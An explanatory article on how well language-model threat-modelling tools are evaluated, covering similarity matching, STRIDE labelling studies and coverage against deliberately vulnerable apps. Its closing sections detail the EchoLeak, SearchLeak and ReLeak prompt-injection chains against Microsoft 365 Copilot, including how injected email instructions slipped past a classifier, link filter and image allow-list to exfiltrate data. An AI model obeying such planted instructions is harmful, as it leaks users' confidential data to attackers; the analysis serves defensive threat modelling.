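The weakness on expert-level threats matters more than a low average, because a team gains most from threats it would not have thought of. For the staff assistant, a novice would probably list a stolen employee password. An expert might notice that the chat log feeds the clerk's false answer back into the prompt even after someone has deleted the manual. A generator that finds only the password threat saves some writing time but adds little to what the team already knows.

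### Matching threats by sentence similarity

The researchers automated the comparison with sentence transformers, which convert each threat description into a vector. A common measure of how close two vectors *a* and *b* are is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

The cosine similarity of two threat descriptions equals 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Software can count the descriptions as the same threat if their similarity exceeds a threshold. *AegisShield* (2025), which compares another generator's output with expert threat models, puts typical thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7.

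Two descriptions can express the same threat in different words, or different threats in nearly the same words. Two invented pairs for the staff assistant show the errors this can cause.

| Human threat | Generated threat | Likely similarity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker reads employees' questions in the chat log | An attacker deletes employees' questions in the chat log | High | False match: the threats differ, but the tool gets credit |
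| A supplier hides white text in a manual to change the payment details | Indirect prompt injection through ingested content | Low | Missed match: the tool found the threat but gets no credit |

The false match raises the tool's measured coverage and precision, and the missed match lowers both. *AegisShield* compares only threats of the same STRIDE type, which would prevent the false match, since reading the log is information disclosure and deleting it is tampering. But this rule creates new missed matches. If an expert files the clerk's hidden line under elevation of privilege and the tool files it under tampering, the software won't compare the two entries, even if their wording is identical.

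The choice of threshold can affect coverage more than the choice of tool. Suppose an expert lists ten threats, and the closest threats in a generated report have similarity scores of 0.82, 0.74, 0.68, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.54, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.38. The same report then has 80% coverage at a threshold of 0.5, 50% at 0.6 and 20% at 0.7. A coverage figure from automatic matching therefore means little unless the researchers also give the threshold and check a sample of matches by hand.

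The way threats are matched could also explain part of the gap on expert-level threats. If experts write long, specific descriptions and a generator writes short, general ones, the descriptions may score as dissimilar even when they concern the same flaw. The gap could equally be real, because a general description often leaves out the detail that made the threat worth reporting.

### Prompts and models

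Mollaeefar and colleagues attribute the differences between tools about equally to the prompting approach and the model's reasoning ability. The prompting techniques included giving the model several examples, supplying background knowledge first, and assigning it a role. The 56 threat models were spread over six tools and two systems, an average of fewer than five per combination, so the split between the two causes is probably approximate.

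A tool may do well in such a test because of a prompt that anyone could copy, or a model that its developer will soon replace. The team using the tool would need to test it again after either one changes. Leo and colleagues, for example, adjusted ThreatForest's prompts to suit one model and expect that moving to a much weaker model would require rewriting them.

Users change the prompt as well, often without meaning to. Shostack warns on the blog Shostack + Friends that small differences in wording that mean nothing to a person can dramatically alter a model's output. If one person describes the staff assistant's "supplier portal" and a colleague calls it a "vendor upload page", they could get different threats. A single run per system would not reveal this.

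### Correct threats missing from the answer key

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, presented at a testing conference in September 2025, used a larger answer key of 745 known threats to 24 systems, or about 31 per system. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, first with one agent and then with two collaborating. They concluded that the models could speed up threat modelling and help testers identify important risks earlier, but that the output lacked the depth and reliability of expert threat models.

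The models suggested some plausible threats that were not in the answer key, so strict scoring would understate their precision. Scores would be too high if a model had been trained on a public answer key. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), which describes a benchmark for threat modelling of cloud infrastructure, warns that many security tests risk confusing memorisation with understanding.

People can instead review the unmatched entries. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) compares a language model's list of attacks and defences for open mobile network equipment with a list compiled by people. The model produced 125 items missing from the human list, which the researchers put in a separate category. Two researchers labelled the model's outputs independently, then settled their disagreements. Manual review is slower than automatic matching, but it avoids treating every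 addition as a mistake. The task was easier than threat modelling because the model only had to extract attacks and defences that others had already described.

Scoring standard codes avoids the problem of comparing sentences. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports precision and recall above 0.70 for a generator of threat models for banking systems, ahead of STRIDE GPT and plain ChatGPT, based on how well the output matched codes from NIST's catalogue of security controls. A correct code does not prove that the tool understood the threat. For instance, a report on the staff assistant could recommend AC-3, the code for enforcing access rights, because of administrators' direct edits and get credit without mentioning that the index exposes the redundancy plan. The generator's developers ran the evaluation themselves, and all the tools did poorly when the text of their answers was compared with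 the reference.

### Labelling six 5G threats

In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested the narrower skill of classifying given threats. They gave eight models from the Llama family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, six threats to 5G networks and asked which STRIDE types applied to each. Three of the models had extra training on telecommunications text and one on cybersecurity text.

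The researchers varied whether the prompt contained examples, whether it used the model's standard chat format, and whether the model always chose the most likely next token or sampled at random. This produced 52 configurations. Each made 36 yes-or-no decisions, one for each pairing of the six types with the six threats, and the answer key contained 14 correct labels.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reduced by the share of answers that were unusable:

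score = [2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)] × (1 − unusable share).

Some answers were unusable because they explained a threat as spoofing but labelled it tampering. Others were blank or named categories that aren't in STRIDE.

The table shows some of the results without random sampling. The last row is a calculation for a program that assigns all six types to every threat.

| Configuration | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Missed labels | Score |
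|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with examples | 11 | 7 | 3 | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 12 | 11 | 2 | 64.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, without examples | 6 | 6 | 8 | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, without examples | 13 | 16 | 0 | 51.6% |
| All six types for every threat | 14 | 22 | 0 | 56.0% |

Only eight of the 52 configurations beat the program that assigns every type. All eight used a model with 8 billion parameters and examples in the prompt. The smallest model in the table missed nothing in its usable answers, but only because it chose 29 of the 30 possible labels.

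Examples raised the average score of the Llama 3 8B group by 16.7 percentage points. This is close to the 18.5-point difference between the average scores of the 3-billion-parameter group and the Llama 3.1 8B group, and is consistent with the finding that prompts matter about as much as models. However, the examples may have given away part of the answer, because one of them and one of the test threats both concerned an attacker forcing a connection to use weaker security.

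Extra training on security or telecommunications did not reliably help. The cybersecurity model's best score was 64.7%, below the 68.8% for the general Llama 3.1 model.

None of the models' outputs expressed uncertainty. It would have been reasonable in one case, where the description of an interception attack gave little more than where it could happen and that security measures were missing. The prompt asked only for labels, which did not encourage expressions of uncertainty.

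Labelling a threat is different from finding one. The description of the eavesdropping threat in this test named information disclosure, spoofing and tampering, so a model could take the labels from the text. To find the clerk's attack, a generator has to identify from a diagram that suppliers can upload files, connect this to the prompt, and work out what a dishonest clerk could do. It could do all that and still choose the wrong STRIDE type, but the mistake would hardly matter to the company because the remedy would be the same.

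### Full marks for five threats

In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) had five models each analyse 26 small web applications. Two researchers marked the generated reports out of 100 using a rubric. The table groups some of the rubric's categories.

| Part of the report | Maximum | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
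|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | 55 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 39.6 | 24.7 |
| Identification of threats | 30 | 29.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| Rating of threats | 10 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Minimum requirements | 5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **92.8** | **87.4** | **81.3** | **46.9** |

The researchers write that GPT-5-mini met all the criteria perfectly, although its average score was 92.8. Even a perfect score would not show that a report was complete. To earn all 30 marks for identifying threats, a report must include at least five distinct threats, each with details such as a STRIDE type, an entry point and a mitigation. About 60 threats applied to the publishing system that the Leuven students analysed, so a report on that system could earn all 30 marks by documenting five threats well, or about 8% of them.

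The web applications have documented vulnerabilities, but the rubric has no category for finding them. More than half its marks are for describing the system, which is useful but can leave the important threats undiscovered. A report on the staff assistant could describe all 12 flows correctly, list five threats to passwords and servers, and score very well without mentioning documents from suppliers.

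GPT-5-mini also had the advantage of possibly having more room for a document with seven graded parts, because the researchers limited the other models' reports to 4,096 tokens but could not set this limit for GPT-5-mini. On a separate course project about threat modelling and Python web application security, GPT-5-mini scored 6.5 out of 10, while Llama 3.1 scored 8.5 in one of its two runs. This is only one project, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the task and the marking scheme.

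People can also be swayed by a report that looks complete. In a post on Shostack + Friends, Shostack criticises a threat model generated by a recent chatbot and included in a *Tom's Hardware* article, calling it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". He objects partly because it starts with assets and likely attackers instead of the four questions. A threat modeller who prefers to start with assets would object less, and the rubric gives up to 15 marks for identifying assets.

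### Useful descriptions and recycled advice

Verreydt and colleagues question whether precision and recall capture what users need. A generated threat can match a reference answer and still be too vague to act on. They use threats that ChatGPT and STRIDE GPT generated for a face recognition system to show which are specific, well reasoned and actionable.

In one threat generated by STRIDE GPT, an attacker uses a high-quality photograph or video of the real user to get past the camera. This threat is specific to how the system works, unlike "User can be spoofed". In another, an attacker steals a feature vector, the list of numbers representing a face, and could use it to identify the person or to train a model that imitates them. This gives the team a reason to protect feature vectors, which might otherwise look harmless.

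Other entries repeat common security knowledge. ChatGPT listed brute force, in which attackers try one feature vector after another, and recommended limiting attempts and locking accounts, advice that would fit almost any login page. STRIDE GPT's list of threats included an instruction to log all successful and failed login attempts. This is a countermeasure, and the reader has to work out which threat it addresses.

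Similarity scores may not penalise entries that give an instruction instead of describing a threat. "Log all authentication attempts" shares many of its words with "a user denies an authentication attempt because the system kept no log", so software could count the two as a match. But a developer reading only the instruction would not learn who might deny what.

### Threats missed and over-produced

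The table lists the types of error described in these studies, with invented examples for the staff assistant. It does not rank them by frequency, because the studies used different tasks and counted errors differently.

| Pattern | Source | Example for the staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed:** threats that experts identify | Mollaeefar and colleagues | The chat log keeps returning the clerk's false answer to the prompt |
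| **Missed:** further effects of a known threat | Carleton University | Someone who reads a supplier's password can also upload files as the supplier |
| **Missed:** threats that a trusted defence does not stop | Siddiq and colleagues | The report dismisses harmful manuals because uploads are encrypted |
| **Over-produced:** generic advice | Verreydt and colleagues | "Attackers may guess passwords" |
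| **Over-produced:** countermeasures listed as threats | Verreydt and colleagues | "Record every file upload" |
| **Over-produced:** extra threat types | Pourhanifeh and colleagues | The hidden line appears under all six STRIDE types |
| **Over-produced:** invented attacks | Siddiq and colleagues | The report warns of "distributed document spoofing" |

The evidence that models miss further effects comes from an earlier Carleton University project, which tested five models on six 5G threats with four prompting techniques. According to Pourhanifeh and colleagues, the models had difficulty recognising secondary threats and sometimes misidentified whose point of view a threat described. This was a labelling task, so it is weaker evidence about reports written from scratch.

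Siddiq and colleagues found language models wrongly claiming that HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, prevents cross-site scripting. A website can still deliver malicious code over an encrypted connection. A generator that overrates a defence in this way may omit the threat or list it with a remedy that doesn't work.

Reviewers can delete unnecessary threats more easily than they can spot missing ones. Asking for a longer list can reduce omissions but add unnecessary entries, as the 5G results show. When given examples, Llama 3 8B missed two labels instead of eight but added 11 wrong ones instead of six.

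These patterns may change as models improve. The models named in the tests, including those in the 5G study published in May 2026, date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available. Newer models may make fewer basic mistakes about HTTPS, but they will still lack information they haven't been given.

### Time spent writing and checking

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports that language models help produce structured threat models faster. Teams also spend time describing the system, checking the output and looking for omissions. A generator most directly replaces the work of writing up threats, which took about half of the Leuven teams' 25 person-hours.

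Checking the output can use up much of the time saved. ThreatForest generated 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each entry, the threats would take 24 minutes and the steps eight hours. This is only a rough estimate, because the two-minute figure is an assumption and these applications differ from the Leuven publishing system. A proper comparison would measure how long people take to produce threat models of the same quality with and without a generator.

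Testing a generator takes a lot of work too. Pourhanifeh and colleagues used only six threats so that they could grade everything by hand, but their design still produced 1,716 answers to read. Shostack estimates that building and running *ACSE-Eval* took a person-year or more. A company could reduce this work by keeping a few of its own systems as test cases, with threat models that several people have reviewed, and rerunning the generator on them whenever its prompt or model changes.

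## Generated reports scored against known vulnerabilities and incidents

Human-written reference threat models omit threats, so Adamov, Fucci and colleagues used known security flaws as the reference instead in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (May 2026). They ran two threat-model generators on applications deliberately made vulnerable for training and counted how many of the known flaws each report covered.

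### Two applications with known flaws

AzureGoat is a web application on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the answer key lists seven flaws in it. VulnBank is a banking application with 63 listed flaws, including ten in its AI customer support.

The researchers drew an architecture diagram and a data-flow diagram for each application. They gave both diagrams to ThreMoLIA, their own generator, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, and to the rule-based Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool. Neither tool received the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in the report described the flaw or a condition that would let someone exploit it.

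On VulnBank, the "0-shot" version of ThreMoLIA received only the diagram. The 1-shot version also received some project documentation, and the 2-shot version received more. (Elsewhere in AI research, "one-shot" usually means that the prompt contains one worked example.) The merged version combines the 1-shot and 2-shot results.

| Application | Tool | Flaws covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
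| AzureGoat | Microsoft tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, 0-shot | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, 1-shot | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, 2-shot | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |

### The gap on ordinary flaws

Microsoft's tool found none of the ten AI flaws, as one would expect from a rule library that doesn't cover language models. The best ThreMoLIA configurations found all ten. But the AI flaws explain less than half of the overall gap between the two tools. Of the other 53 flaws, Microsoft's tool found 35 (66%), and the merged ThreMoLIA result included 48 (91%).

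None of AzureGoat's seven known vulnerabilities involves AI, yet Microsoft's tool missed three of them. One was cross-site scripting, the threat Microsoft uses to illustrate its rules. The tool found all of VulnBank's flaws that run in a user's browser, so it may have missed this one because of the element type the researchers chose in their diagram of AzureGoat.

ThreMoLIA's lead over Microsoft's tool on ordinary flaws could be much smaller when both have the same information. With only the diagram, ThreMoLIA found 46 flaws in VulnBank. If those included all ten AI flaws, it found 36 ordinary ones, one more than Microsoft's tool. In that case, much of the 48 might come from the extra documents and the merging. An analyst using Microsoft's tool could have read the same documents and drawn a more detailed diagram.

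More documentation didn't always help, since the 2-shot version found two fewer flaws than the 1-shot version. If the merged result contains everything from both, 48 flaws appeared in both results, six only in the 1-shot result, four only in the 2-shot result, and five in neither.

A team with no answer key would have trouble noticing those five. It might reason that the 1-shot version found 48 of the 52 flaws in the 2-shot result, or about 92%, so the 54 flaws the 1-shot version found must be about 92% of the total. That gives an estimate of 54 ÷ (48/52) = 58.5 flaws, and the merged report, with 58, would look complete. The estimate is too low because the two versions used the same model and the same diagram, so they tended to miss the same flaws.

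### How far to trust the coverage figures

Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives. They argue that a system can have any number of valid threats, so an entry that fits STRIDE or another framework can be valid even if it matches no known flaw. They also relied on ThreMoLIA's automatic check to remove invented threats, and left precision for a later paper. Their argument is reasonable for any single entry, but it means that extra entries can raise a report's score and never lower it. A team choosing between the tools would want to know how many entries it would have to read to find those 58 flaws.

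The number of runs also favours ThreMoLIA. The researchers ran each configuration three times and used "aggregated" results, without explaining how they combined them. If one success in three was enough, a flaw that ThreMoLIA finds in half of its runs would count as covered 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), or 98.4% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶) in a merged result that draws on six runs. Microsoft's tool ran once per application, and its rules would give the same answer every time. The researchers acknowledge that the merged result costs more than one run of Microsoft's tool. A team that cares mainly about coverage may accept the cost of six runs, but it should not expect 92% coverage from one run.

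ThreMoLIA's developers also ran the test and prepared the diagrams. They acknowledge that matching threats to flaws takes judgement, but the paper doesn't mention a second scorer or any attempt to hide which tool had written each threat.

Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have learned about their flaws in training. The researchers renamed the applications in everything they gave the model, but the architecture stayed the same, and a bank with an AI support feature and a familiar set of components might still be recognisable. A private application with newly planted flaws would be a stronger test.

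The study has no result for GPT-5 alone on the same diagram, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from ThreMoLIA's catalogues and checks and how much comes from the model. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.

### When a general threat covers a specific flaw

Suppose a banking application lets customers see other people's balances by changing an account number in a web request. If a generated report lists the threat "A logged-in user could read another customer's data," the flaw counts as covered under the scoring rule.

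If the developers had written the access check correctly, the diagram would look the same, since it doesn't show individual checks in the code, and the generator would have the same reasons to list the threat. So the report can't show whether the flaw exists. Coverage in this study measures whether a report directs people to the right kind of problem, which is about as much as a report can do at the design stage, before any code exists.

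But the rule rewards vague entries. VulnBank has nine authentication and authorisation flaws, and a lenient marker might accept "An attacker could bypass authentication or authorisation" as covering all nine, even though a developer would learn almost nothing from it.

One way to measure the effect of broad wording would be to add to the answer key 63 flaws that VulnBank does not have, without telling the marker which flaws are real. If a report covered 58 of the 63 real flaws and 50 of the absent ones, its 92% score would mostly reflect broad wording. Covering an absent flaw is not a mistake in a design-stage report, but the comparison would show how specific the report was to VulnBank.

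The answer key also lists each flaw separately, so a report gets no extra credit for explaining how weaknesses connect, even though real attacks often combine several.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Generated reports can also be scored against a documented attack on a working product. One example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. Aim Labs, a security firm's research group, found it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that May.

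To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send an email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material, follow the email's instructions, and put a secret into the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the secret out by automatically loading the image, as in Brauchler's Bard example. The attacker could not know what the employee would ask, so the email covered many workplace topics and a wide range of questions would retrieve part of it. *PoisonedRAG* had avoided this problem by choosing its target questions in advance.

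Microsoft had defences at several of these points. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from answers, but missed links written in some formats. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) matched the steps to OWASP's 2023 list. The last column of the table below gives the closest current names for the entries they chose. The middle column follows the diagram rules from the staff assistant example.

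| Step | Would a DFD show the crossing? | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email reaches the mailbox | Yes, as a flow from an external entity | Prompt injection |
| Copilot puts the email into a prompt with internal files | Only with a boundary around the prompt | Excessive agency |
| The answer brings an outside address to the employee | It shows the answer, but not the address inside it | Improper output handling |
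| The browser requests the image | Only if the browser is a separate process | Sensitive information disclosure |
| An approved service passes the request to the attacker | Only if the diagram includes that service and its link to the internet | Improper output handling, sensitive information disclosure |
| The answer never mentions the email | No crossing to show | Misinformation (formerly overreliance) |

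An ordinary diagram would show how the attack enters but could easily omit how the data leaves. The approved service is the hardest part to anticipate because it belongs to Microsoft Teams, so someone diagramming Copilot has little reason to include it. The staff assistant has the same gap, because its planned defence of blocking outside images would fail if any internal service fetched outside web addresses for any requester.

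Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack. They rated eight defences against each part of the chain, but they ran no experiments, so the ratings are predictions, even though they at one point describe them as results "in our tests".

A report's score on EchoLeak would depend on which catalogue mapping is used. Reddy and Gujral map EchoLeak to five OWASP entries. Ravia names three and considers indirect prompt injection the best single description. The record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists one weakness, a general one for injection. A report that mentioned only prompt injection would therefore cover 20%, 33% or 100% of the listed items, respectively.

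### Would a list of threats have revealed the chain?

Suppose a generator had analysed Copilot in 2024 and listed four threats: instructions in an email, outside links in answers, images that load automatically, and a service that fetches outside addresses. The team could have marked the first three as mitigated, because it had a classifier, a filter and a list of approved sites, and given the fourth a low priority, because fetching a web address reveals nothing secret by itself. The attack would still have worked, although each decision looks sensible on its own.

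Multiplying probabilities could make this worse. If each of three defences stops 90% of attempts, multiplying gives a 0.1³, or one in a thousand, chance of getting past all three, but this is right only for an attacker who tries once, blindly. An attacker with access to the same product can work on one defence at a time, keep whatever gets past it, and combine the results into an attack that succeeds nearly every time. Ravia describes Aim Labs' research as working roughly this way.

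Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack chain against Copilot, which Microsoft has also fixed. The attack required three flaws, each of which might seem manageable on its own.

A team can't simply list every combination, because the staff assistant's 79 questions form 79,079 groups of three. Most of these groups are irrelevant because they combine threats from unconnected parts of the system, so following text along the flows greatly narrows the search. In Brauchler's table of data sources and output destinations, one cell would pair "incoming email" with "the employee's browser", and the analyst would have to ask what could pass between them.

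Willison, a software developer who commented on Ravia's research in a blog post of the same title, uses a shorter check, in which a system is exposed if it can access private data, takes in text that an attacker could write, and can send data out. The staff assistant meets all three conditions as long as its chat page loads outside images.

A list can also reveal a chain if one entry describes the whole chain. Ravia proposes such an entry, "LLM scope violation", for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia's employer had developed a product to stop scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to name a new category. The name is still useful because it describes what crosses the boundary, however the malicious text is worded.

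Jedrzejewski and colleagues planned to have ThreMoLIA describe threats using ATLAS tactics, which could help connect the steps of an attack. The VulnBank test could not show whether it does. A score for attack chains would have to mark the connections between steps separately from the steps themselves. A report that mentioned five of EchoLeak's six steps in unrelated entries would score 83% for the steps and zero for the chain.

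### Hindsight and later attacks

Anyone who has read about EchoLeak can draw the missing arrow to the Teams service, so a fairer test is what an analyst could have known at the end of 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, which the employee then had to click. Willison says the same pattern had already appeared in a dozen products. An analyst could therefore have foreseen the general attack chain, but would have needed testing, not a diagram, to find out which links the filter failed to recognise.

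Attacks published after EchoLeak test foresight better, because a team that updated its threat model in mid-2025 could not have known about them. In December 2026, the research team that published EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as turning emails into data theft. The details in the table's last row come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

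| Attack on Copilot | Way in | What the employee does | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link attack, fixed July 2024 | Email | Clicks a link in the answer | The link itself |
| EchoLeak, published June 2025 | Email | Uses Copilot normally | An image address, through a Teams service |
| SearchLeak, published June 2026 | Instructions inside a link to Copilot's search page | Clicks the link | An image address, through Bing |
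| ReLeak, published December 2026 | Email | Uses Copilot normally | An image address, through Bing; addresses in generated documents; programs run in Copilot's sandbox |

A 2025 threat model would have stayed useful for longer if the team had worded its threats generally. "The Teams preview service can forward data" was a closed issue once Microsoft had fixed it, but "Any approved service that fetches outside addresses can forward data" would have given the team a reason to check Bing a year before SearchLeak. Neither wording covers generated documents or the sandbox. To find those, the team would have had to add Copilot's other functions to the diagram.

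SearchLeak's entry point would also be easy to miss. A diagram would show the question coming from the employee, who has logged in properly, but the attacker wrote it. Asking who wrote the text that reaches the model would reveal this, as it does for the clerk's manual.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, analyses combined attacks by looking for cut sets, which are groups of controls that together close every path. For ReLeak, let *E* mean that Copilot follows instructions in an email, and let *X₁*, *X₂* and *X₃* be the three ways out. The attacker succeeds if

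*E* ∧ (*X₁* ∨ *X₂* ∨ *X₃*).

The defender can either prevent *E* or close all three exits, but closing the exits works only until the product gains another one. Reddy and Gujral suggest weakening *E* by leaving outside emails out of answers unless the employee asks for them. However, an assistant that can't read a customer's email alongside the company's price list is less useful.

Matsuoka also warns against treating evidence for each step as evidence for the combination. The warning applies to ReLeak, which showed each exit working but did not run all three in one attack.

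These cases are an imperfect benchmark for generated reports. Researchers found the flaws, and neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak has any known victims. The cases also all come from one heavily studied product, and none of the accounts describes a test of a threat-report generator. The scoring rule from the VulnBank study would also give too much credit here. The sentence "An email could contain instructions that Copilot follows" describes a condition behind EchoLeak and all three ReLeak flaws. Each of the four has its own CVE number, so a report with that one sentence would score four out of four without identifying any way for the data to get out.
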